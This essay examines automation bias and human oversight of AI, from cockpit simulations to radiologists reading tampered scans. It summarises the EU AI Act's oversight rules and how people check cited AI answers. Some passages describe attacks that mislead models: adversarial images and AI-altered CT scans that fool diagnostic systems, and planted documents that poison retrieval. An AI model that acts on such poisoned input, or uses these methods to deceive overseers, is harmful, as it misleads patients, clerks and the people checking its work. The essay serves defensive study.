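The 0.36 in the table is close to the result of Skitka's experiment, where students refused 35% of the aid's false instructions. Their gauges were always right, so i was 1 and v × d was about 0.35. We can't separate v from d in that experiment, but we can in the life-support simulation with 88 students, which recorded what each student opened. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, gives an earlier account of that simulation. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings they needed. If everyone else opened them, v was 82 out of 88, or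 0.93. Of those 82, 77 rejected the diagnosis, so d was about 0.94. This counts as a failure the one student who noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway.

These students succeeded 88% of the time, so training could have improved their results by at most 12 percentage points. If half of their readings had come from the same false source as the diagnosis, their success rate would have fallen to 44%.

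The model covers events only up to the point where the person notices a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, argues that catching errors also depends on how well the available interventions work. The Lufthansa crew knew that something was wrong long before they found the switch that fixed it. The framework also lists spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks. This is important because manipulation can corrupt the original data, which an ordinary model error usually leaves intact.

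### What agreement is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one explanation over another. For two displays that agree, it is the chance of agreement if the data are genuine divided by the chance of agreement if they are false. Displays that share a source agree in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement is not evidence either way. Adding more displays from that source doesn't change the ratio.

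Suppose a person who thinks there is a 10% chance that the data are false checks a second source and sees no discrepancy. Suppose also that genuine data always appear to agree with the second source, and that d is still 0.9.

| Chance that the source is separate (i) | Chance of seeing agreement if the data are false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the data are still false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.1% |
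| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Someone who wrongly believes that the displays have separate sources will estimate the remaining risk at 1.1% when it is really 10%, while someone who knows they share a source loses only the time spent looking. The danger is therefore greatest when people can't tell which displays share a source, as is often the case in an aircraft that uses GPS in more than a dozen systems.

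### When nearly all flags are false

Software can make the comparison and flag cases that look wrong, so the person doesn't have to remember to do it. Suppose attackers spoof 1 case in 1,000, and the software flags 80% of spoofed cases and 2% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are spoofed, and the software flags 80 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only 80 of the 2,078 flagged cases, or about 4%, are spoofed.

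The same software would be much more useful where spoofing is common. If attackers spoofed 1 case in 10, about 82% of its flags would be correct. Where attacks are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching every attack. Catching all 100 spoofed cases would raise the share of correct flags to only 5%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 44%.

Monitors learn what a flag means mostly from experience. If about 4% of flags are correct, the first five flags would all be false for about 82% of monitors, and the first 20 would all be false for 46%. The A320 pilots in the simulator obeyed an average of 4.5 false collision commands before they turned the system down. Many monitors might therefore give up on such software before it had caught anything.

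According to *Humans and Automation*, false alarms commonly lead people to neglect or underuse automation, and they often occur because nobody considered how rare the danger was when setting the alarm's sensitivity. Giving up on checking flags can also be reasonable. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, finding one spoofed case takes more than four hours. That is worthwhile if the case could bring down an aircraft, but perhaps not if it would only put a wrong date in a report.

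Some evidence favours sensitive alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a steering task while an imperfect alert helped them watch for aircraft on a collision course. One version of the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms, while a more sensitive version missed 4 and gave 16. Pilots complied less readily with the sensitive version, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that extra false alarms can be justified because misses have serious consequences.

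But 46 of the 80 aircraft in each condition were real conflicts, so even the sensitive alert was right 72% of the time it sounded. The result is a good reason not to design an alarm that rarely sounds, though we can infer little from it about an alarm that is right 4% of the time.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Telling people that an aid can fail takes less work than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised the same kind of simulated life-support system, with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and an experimenter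 told them which faults they had detected.

In the 100-minute test, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and gave a false diagnosis for the last one.

| Result | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
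| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors at first, although the groups were small (the percentages match 8 of 10 students in one and 2 of 11 in the other). By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned did about as well as those who had practiced. They had presumably learned from the first fault, which became obvious when the cabin readings went far out of range. Falsified data may never make a fault obvious, so someone monitoring spoofed inputs cannot count on learning from the first miss.

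Practising with missed faults did not reduce commission errors, though with 23 students the 2008 experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Students in both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students practised with false diagnoses instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. People evidently learn which function of an aid to distrust, so there is no single v for a person or a system.

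The 88-student experiment suggests that experiencing the right kind of failure helps. Reichenbach and colleagues gave half of the students a false diagnosis early in the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed another false diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Those who had seen the early failure also checked slightly more for two hours (97% of the necessary readings, against 92%), but the experiment did not test whether this difference would last a month.

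The raw readings were accurate in all these exercises, so students learned to trust them over the aid. That works when only the aid is faulty, but it could fail under spoofing, where the raw readings may be false too. A course on falsified data would need some exercises in which the nearest readings agree with the false advice and the student has to find a source further away.

### Why a second monitor may add little

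Skitka found no significant benefit from a second crew member but did not record how often each person checked. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They had 36 people do three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, including checking an automated system against its raw data. Some worked alone on this task, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same system and that only the team's result would count.

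People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 trials, while people with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125 trials, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had checked as many trials as a person alone and chosen them independently, the pair would have covered about 137. There were too few pairs to rule out a small advantage over one person. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked (v), not how many errors they caught.

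*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, in which the automation did fail. People who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than those of one person. Reduced effort alone would not usually produce a result this poor, because two independent monitors who each find 25% fewer failures should together still find more than someone working alone, unless that person already finds more than 89%. The partners may therefore have missed many of the same failures, though the experiments may have been too small to detect a modest advantage for pairs.

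When people working in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs then did better than individuals. The feedback restored effort that people had withdrawn because someone else was checking, so this result does not show that feedback would make a lone monitor check more than usual. It therefore need not conflict with the simulator study in which holding airline pilots accountable made no difference.

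A second monitor raises v and perhaps d, but does not change i if both people look at the same source. With the values used earlier (v = 0.4, d = 0.9, i = 0.5), adding a second person who works just as hard would raise the chance of catching false data from 18% to 30%. Giving one person a source that is certainly separate would raise it to 36%.

### Does easier checking help?

Checking a drug recommendation may require reading several references, which takes longer than checking a number against a gauge. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies to find out whether the difficulty of verification affects automation bias. They found the bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. This challenges the view in human factors research that the bias results mainly from doing several tasks at once.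 They suggest that designers might reduce the bias by making decisions take less mental effort.

The review compares studies that differed in many other ways, and few of them reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a direct test, conflicts with the review. Participants made both omission and commission errors with software that checks prescriptions, but neither task complexity nor interruptions affected how many they made. The software greatly reduced prescribing errors when its alerts were correct. According to the study, attempts to make people verify such alerts have had little success.

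The two findings can both be right, because a harder prescribing task does not necessarily make checking harder. In the life-support simulation, students checked the most complex faults less thoroughly, which fits the review. None of these studies varied only the number of steps needed to reach a sound source, which would be the most useful test for AI. An interface could put the original document one click away for some people and behind a separate login for others, then record who opens it.

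Recent work gives reason to expect the problem to grow with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's plan describes what it will do. This is a position paper that relies on other researchers' studies and does not test a remedy.

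### Five predictions for people who monitor AI

The cases from aircraft and ships suggest five things about people who monitor AI systems whose inputs have been falsified. Some are better supported than others. A doctor or analyst also usually has more time than a pilot and can ask a colleague.

1. **Monitors will often follow false advice when checking takes effort.** Skitka's students and the airline pilots who received a false fire message all had accurate instruments to check, and most still followed the false advice. For AI, more people should follow wrong advice when the original scan or document is harder to reach. If they follow it just as often with the source open beside the answer, effort is not the main cause.

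2. **Agreement from a shared source will reassure monitors wrongly.** The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* are the clearest case. A doctor who opens an altered scan, or a reader who follows a link to a planted document, should likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians' confidence rose with AI support even when a right answer became wrong, although the inputs there were not falsified.

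3. **Monitors will find silent corruption late and take it for an ordinary fault.** The *Royal Majesty* sailed for more than 33 hours on a false position, and the student pilots in Florida appeared to assume at first that an instrument had failed. People checking AI should blame a poor scan, a software bug or a model's habit of making things up before they suspect an attacker. The prediction is wrong if many of them suspect tampering without a prompt.

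4. **Monitors will obey false alarms at first and later disable them.** Most of the A320 pilots did this with the false terrain alarm. No rule makes a doctor act on an alert within seconds, so initial obedience may be weaker with AI. The later neglect has a likely counterpart in what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

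5. **Warnings of tampering will help during an attack and reduce accuracy otherwise.** The results at Munich pointed this way but were not statistically significant, which makes this the least certain prediction. A fair test for AI needs both genuine and altered cases, with and without a warning, and has to count how often people reject genuine ones.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to supply it in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system automatically or too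 much, which the Act calls automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They argue that the Act places the duty to enable awareness of this bias on the wrong party, or at least on too few. The bias arises where people use the system, and its causes include workload and organisation, which the provider does not control. The deployer, such as a hospital or public authority, must assign competent overseers, but the duty concerning automation bias applies only to the provider.

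None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

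The amended Article 4, which Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page quotes, places a broader duty on both providers and deployers. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, including awareness of risks. These measures could include teaching staff about automation bias, though the article does not name it.

The experiments suggest that awareness will help somewhat with commission errors and much less with omission errors. Skitka's lesson on the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the students who had only a warning had the awareness that Article 14 describes, yet 80% of them failed to notice the first fault that the aid missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with Skitka's result because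 the lesson reduced commission errors without eliminating them.

*Check the box!* reports a similar test with an AI system that helps people choose job applicants. On the first task, participants who had learned that the system could make errors clicked on one type of detailed information 22 times on average, against 12 in the control group and 15 among those made responsible for the decision. But the participants who had learned about errors also spent about half as long as the control group on a less detailed level of information, so this knowledge may have changed where they looked more than how much they checked. Individuals also varied a lot.

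Awareness can raise v but not i, so it would not help a doctor who has only an altered scan to check. Article 14 does not require a source separate from the system's input, but it would allow a provider to build in a link to the original file in a separate archive. Its requirement that overseers be able to detect anomalies gives some reason to do so.

Enforcing the awareness duty will also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proving an overseer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard could require tests with planted errors, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. Tests that altered the input as well as the output would also show whether overseers had a separate source and used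 it.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Cymek's experiments suggest that each person may leave the work to the other unless both expect feedback on their own decisions. They also need evidence other than the image that the system matched, because two people who separately examine the same altered photograph can both confirm a false identification.

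## Doctors given tampered scans or wrong AI advice

When a doctor reads a scan with an AI system, the AI may give wrong advice about a genuine image, the image may be altered to mislead only the AI, or it may be altered to mislead the doctor too. These cases match, in order, the three arrangements: wrong advice with sound gauges, false input with a separate sound source, and a shared false source. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, also distinguishes AI that misinterprets a real image from an image that is itself false. It concludes that radiologists who use AI need to verify that the input is authentic.

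### Wrong advice about a genuine image

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on wrong advice in radiology. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave it credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

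| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the other groups to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was. Diagnostic Imaging reports that these 11 radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months.

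The radiologists already had the mammogram in front of them, so difficulty reaching the source does not explain why they followed wrong advice. This counts against part of the first prediction, that such errors come from the effort of checking. But reading a mammogram takes far more judgement than reading a gauge, and a radiologist who hesitates between two ratings has some reason to side with a tool that has just been right ten times in a row.

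*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. All 27 radiologists received suggestions, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated the same 12 images unaided.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

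Judging by the numbers, each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that long experience removes the bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found conflicting results across studies on whether experts show automation bias at all.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

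Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group still got about 62% of the diagnoses right in those three cases.

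The physicians did much better than the radiologists did with wrong suggestions. This may be partly because the physicians did not have to consult the model, and only about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. The tasks also differed too much for a close comparison. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but the course evidently did not make them immune to wrong advice. This fits the earlier evidence that awareness of automation bias, which the EU's AI Act relies on, gives only limited protection.

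The trial had no group working without advice, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below it.

Doctors may find advice harder to resist when it arrives before they have formed an opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study published in September 2026, tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information. The study reported a sign of overreliance.

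### When the alteration misleads only the model

Models can be very vulnerable to altered images. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes a model that classed breast tumours as benign or malignant. An attack cut its accuracy from 98.90% to 10.99%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the attack must have steered the model towards wrong answers.

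In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) explain why a radiologist may catch an attack that relies on invisible changes. The attack leaves the visible signs of disease intact, so the model's wrong answer doesn't match what the radiologist sees. The model may be responding to faint patterns of pixels, while the radiologist judges the shape and texture of the tissue.

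The doctor's own reading of the scan is still only a partly independent check. The doctor and the model receive the same file, so an attacker who can change invisible details may be able to change visible ones too. The doctor also usually sees the model's answer, which can influence how they read the image.

When an attack alters only the model, the doctor sees what radiologists saw in the mammography experiment, a readable image and a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists in that experiment chose the right rating only one time in five. They had an accurate image every time but mostly failed to use it. Radiologists might make better use of the image if they recorded their own reading before seeing the model's.

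### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

*CT-GAN* (2019), by Mirsky and colleagues, tested alterations that could mislead both radiologists and AI. The researchers used AI to add lung tumours to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, examined the scans, as did an AI model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

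The radiologists first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were false. The researchers then told them about the attack and asked them to look for tampering in 20 more scans, half of which were false.

| Alteration | Success rate before radiologists were told | Success rate after they were told | False scans that misled the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours added | 99.2% | 70% | 30 of 30 |
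| Tumours removed | 95.8% | 90% | 26 of 30 |

The published success rates before the warning do not quite match the detailed results. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, or 98.9%. The published 99.2% is the average for the three radiologists and the AI. The radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed, or 90%. By that count, the warning may have made no difference to how often they missed removed tumours. The paper also describes the AI as completely fooled, but the AI still detected cancer in four of the scans with tumours removed.

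The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan, so carelessness does not explain these results. They judged that all the added tumours needed some follow-up, and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Before the warning, only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise near a removed tumour. This fits the prediction that people will mistake silent corruption for an ordinary fault, if they notice it at all.

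The AI reported cancer in all ten genuine cancer scans and in all 30 scans with added tumours, so its agreement with a radiologist would have been no evidence that a tumour was real. Because the experiment did not test whether such agreement would make a radiologist more confident, it supports only half of the prediction about false reassurance.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the readers agreed so closely. But readers shown the same convincing fake will tend to agree even if another radiologist would have spotted it. The exact rates remain uncertain with only three readers.

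After the warning, the radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removals. They also reported a removal in 5 of 23 places where nobody had removed anything, so most of their reports of removed tumours were wrong. They did better with added tumours, and one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of them. But this part of the experiment used only seven added tumours, so the fall from 99.2% to 70% is a rough estimate.

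A radiologist can detect cruder tampering. In a separate test, one of the radiologists examined ten scans with tumours that the researchers had pasted in and ten with genuine tumours. The radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also judged three of the genuine scans to be fake.

### Practice at spotting false mammograms

Zhou and colleagues also tested mammograms altered to mislead both people and an AI model. The model had correctly classified 363 of the original images, but it changed its answer for 251 of them when given the altered versions. It did so for 42 of the 44 images in which the researchers had removed signs of cancer and 209 of the 319 in which they had added them.

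Five breast radiologists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them fake, and judged whether each was real. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake version and the difference between them, and judged 440 new images.

| Experience in breast imaging | False images spotted, before and after practice | Real images recognised, before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
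| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Across the five readers, practice raised the average share of false images spotted from 46% to 49% and lowered the average share of real images recognised from 83% to 78%. One radiologist clearly got better at spotting fakes, with little loss in recognising real images. Another mostly became more suspicious of every image, and the least experienced got worse at spotting fakes. The two radiologists who spent the most time looking at the images were the least accurate.

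These results offer some support for the prediction that warnings of tampering will cause people to reject genuine data. The support is indirect because the radiologists already knew that images might be false, and the researchers tested practice instead of a warning. Nobody had to make a diagnosis, so the study does not show how suspicion would affect patients.

### Newer fakes and larger studies

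Making a false scan now takes much less skill than in 2019, when Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own system on lung scans. For *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten image editors that follow written instructions, including general-purpose products, to add or remove signs of disease in real chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the back of the eye.

Newer image generators can produce more realistic medical images. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the images from an older type of generator as AI-generated, but missed more than three quarters of those from a newer type. Their level of experience made little difference.

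How many fakes doctors spot depends heavily on how the images were made. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists recognised 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones, and their accuracy rose to 96.7% when they voted as a group. Voting works if readers make different mistakes, so it would not have helped in the CT experiment before the warning, when nearly everyone accepted the same false tumours.

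Experts did little better than chance on other images. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of synthetic brain scans as synthetic, but also 16.7% of real ones. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (October 2026), which tested research figures rather than patients' scans, 24 expert reviewers were right only 50.5% of the time about whether laboratory images were forged.

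Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether radiologists noticed fake X-rays unprompted and whether they could spot them after a warning. They first gave 17 radiologists from six countries 154 X-rays to diagnose and rate for quality, without revealing that half came from ChatGPT. Seven of the 17 realised that some images were artificial. The press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), says the researchers had asked the radiologists whether they noticed anything unusual. The 41% it reports is the share of radiologists who realised some images were fake, not the share of fakes they caught.

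Seven of the 17 radiologists were suspicious, more than the prediction about silent corruption would suggest. But each had seen 77 fakes and had answered a question that invited suspicion, and the other ten still noticed nothing. A doctor who sees one false X-ray among thousands of real ones would have far fewer clues.

Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. They averaged 70% on a second set, which came from a generator built for chest X-rays. Years of experience had no measurable effect, whereas experienced doctors did better in the studies of wrong advice. Experience teaches radiologists what disease looks like, which helps them judge advice about a real image, but a convincing fake shows the same signs of disease.

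Most of these studies tested wholly artificial images, but an attacker who wants to change one patient's diagnosis would more likely alter a real scan. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of image. Four radiologists spotted 56.1% of the X-rays that two general-purpose AI models had generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a real, normal X-ray.

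Across both kinds, the radiologists spotted 45% of the fakes and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real images. Zhou and colleagues consider some extra false alarms acceptable if more fakes are caught. Whether they are acceptable depends on how common fakes are. If 1 X-ray in 1,000 were fake, fewer than 1 in 100 of these radiologists' suspicions would be right. Pilots turned their alarms down in similar conditions, but none of these studies tested whether doctors would stop reporting suspicions or switch off a detector.

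The 7.6% figure might not apply in a hospital, because 80% of the images in the experiment were synthetic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how vigilant the readers were and how readily they called an image false.

Software may be better than people at spotting fakes. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a detector that outperformed human experts on several types of medical image. However, *HexMIL* (2026) notes that detectors still perform poorly on images from generators that were not in their training data. An attacker can choose a new generator, so a detector's results on familiar fakes are a poor guide to how well it would protect against an attack.

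### Evidence from outside the image

A doctor with a convincing false scan has several possible independent checks, but each has a weakness.

| Source | Why it could be independent | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scans | The hospital made them before the attack | The attacker can alter the archive, or the disease could plausibly be new |
| A repeat scan | It measures the patient again | It passes through the same compromised network |
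| A biopsy or other test | It does not use the image | Nobody orders one because the false scan looks normal |
| Clinical notes | They record symptoms and other findings | They repeat a conclusion drawn from the false scan |
| A digital signature made at the scanner | Any later change to the file breaks it | The change came before the signature, or nobody verifies it |

Whether earlier scans are independent depends on where the hospital keeps them. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues showed they could intercept scans on their way from the scanner to the archive. They also point out that an attacker with access to the archive server could reach every scan stored there. An earlier scan kept by another hospital or on a separate system would be a stronger check.

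Other tests are more likely to expose an added tumour than a removed one. An added tumour usually leads to more tests, so a biopsy may reveal the error, though the patient will have had an unnecessary procedure. When a tumour has been removed from the scan, the doctor sees no reason to order more tests. The error may then be found only through symptoms, earlier results or a routine follow-up, possibly too late.

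A digital signature does not have this weakness, because software can check every scan, including the normal ones, without relying on a doctor to see or suspect tampering. The scanner uses a secret key to produce a code from the file, and viewing software uses that code to detect whether the file has changed since. But a signature cannot show that an AI has interpreted a genuine scan correctly, and hospitals with old equipment might have many unsigned files that staff learn to accept.

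The standard file format for medical images already allowed digital signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive using them. In 2026, RSNA's recommended solutions included signing images when they are captured, and Wang and colleagues also recommended this.

None of these reader studies tested whether earlier scans, other test results or a signature help doctors recognise a false image. Zhou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a radiologist with the patient's history and earlier images would quickly notice if someone had swapped in an entirely different picture. A subtle change to the patient's own scan would be harder to recognise, because the rest of the scan would still match those records.

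The closest test is the second part of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which showed radiologists each altered X-ray they had missed beside a real X-ray of the same disease. They picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for one AI model and 84.4% for the other. Guessing would give 50%, so these scores fit radiologists recognising about 58% and 69% of the fakes and guessing the rest.

Seeing a genuine image beside the false one therefore helped a great deal, although some readers gained more than others. The most experienced radiologist scored at least 97% for both models, while the least experienced scored 61% and 79%. But they all knew that exactly one image in each pair was false, which no doctor would know in practice. The real X-ray also came from a different patient, and Wang and colleagues note that doctors usually have no matched real image to compare. An earlier scan of the same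 patient could serve as the comparison if it came from a system the attacker had not reached.

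## People checking AI answers built on false documents

A doctor who suspects that a scan has been altered can order another test, but someone reading an AI system's answer often has only the answer and a few links, which may lead to false documents. Researchers have studied how people check AI answers and how much they trust citations, but have seldom given people answers based on deliberately falsified documents.

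### From a question to a cited answer

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, so it may lack recent facts or a company's internal documents. Retrieval supplies them in four steps:

1. A person asks a question.
2. Software searches a collection, such as the web or a company's files, and ranks the documents by how closely they match the question.
3. The software passes the top few documents to the model along with the question.
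4. The model writes an answer and cites the documents.

The search ranks documents by similarity. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this kind of search does not penalise a plausible document for being misleading.

In an invented example, a clerk asks a company's AI assistant how long to keep supplier contracts. The company's rule is seven years, but someone has added a memo with a three-year rule to the shared files. The memo closely matches the question, so the search ranks it first. The assistant answers "three years" and cites the memo. The clerk opens the link, finds the same figure and shreds the four-year-old contracts. The legal department's register still gives the correct period, but nothing prompts the clerk to check it.

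Opening the link would have shown whether the AI had misread the memo or invented the citation, but not whether the memo itself was false. Similarly, the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* could not reveal the receiver's error.

A planted document can also make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on questions it had answered correctly without documents, this time supplying a text with one assertion changed to support a wrong answer. Models switched to the wrong answer more often when told to give priority to the documents than when allowed to use prior knowledge. A company has good reason to give its documents priority, since they are usually more current than the model's training, but doing so also makes the assistant easier to mislead.

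### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The clerk might have avoided the mistake by doing some independent research. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how well people judge answers from a model that knows more than they do. The model's errors in both studies were ordinary ones, not caused by planted documents. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

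In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four questions. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes per question, and then answered again. They had no outside sources. Each person's set included exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

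Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting all its original answers. They also moved towards those answers when the model was wrong. On average, the odds they gave to its answer roughly doubled when it was wrong and more than quadrupled when it was right.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was originally wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Questioning the model might work less well when its answer comes from a planted document, because the model can keep relying on the same false text without contradicting itself.

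Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy. But in an unplanned analysis, participants who read them did better when the model was wrong.

People in the second study had far more time and an outside source. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without using other AI systems. About half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer.

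| What people had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research only | 73% |
| GPT-4's answers, accepted without checking | 75% |

After finishing their research, participants gave the correct answer roughly twice the odds they had given it after reading GPT-4's answer. This gain must have come from the questions GPT-4 got right, because participants also became more confident in its answer when it was wrong. Even the later participants, who received $15 for each correct answer, became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

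Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's answer. For example, an answer about a Lojban sentence might explain five words correctly and one wrongly, and a reader who confirms the five may think the whole answer is correct.

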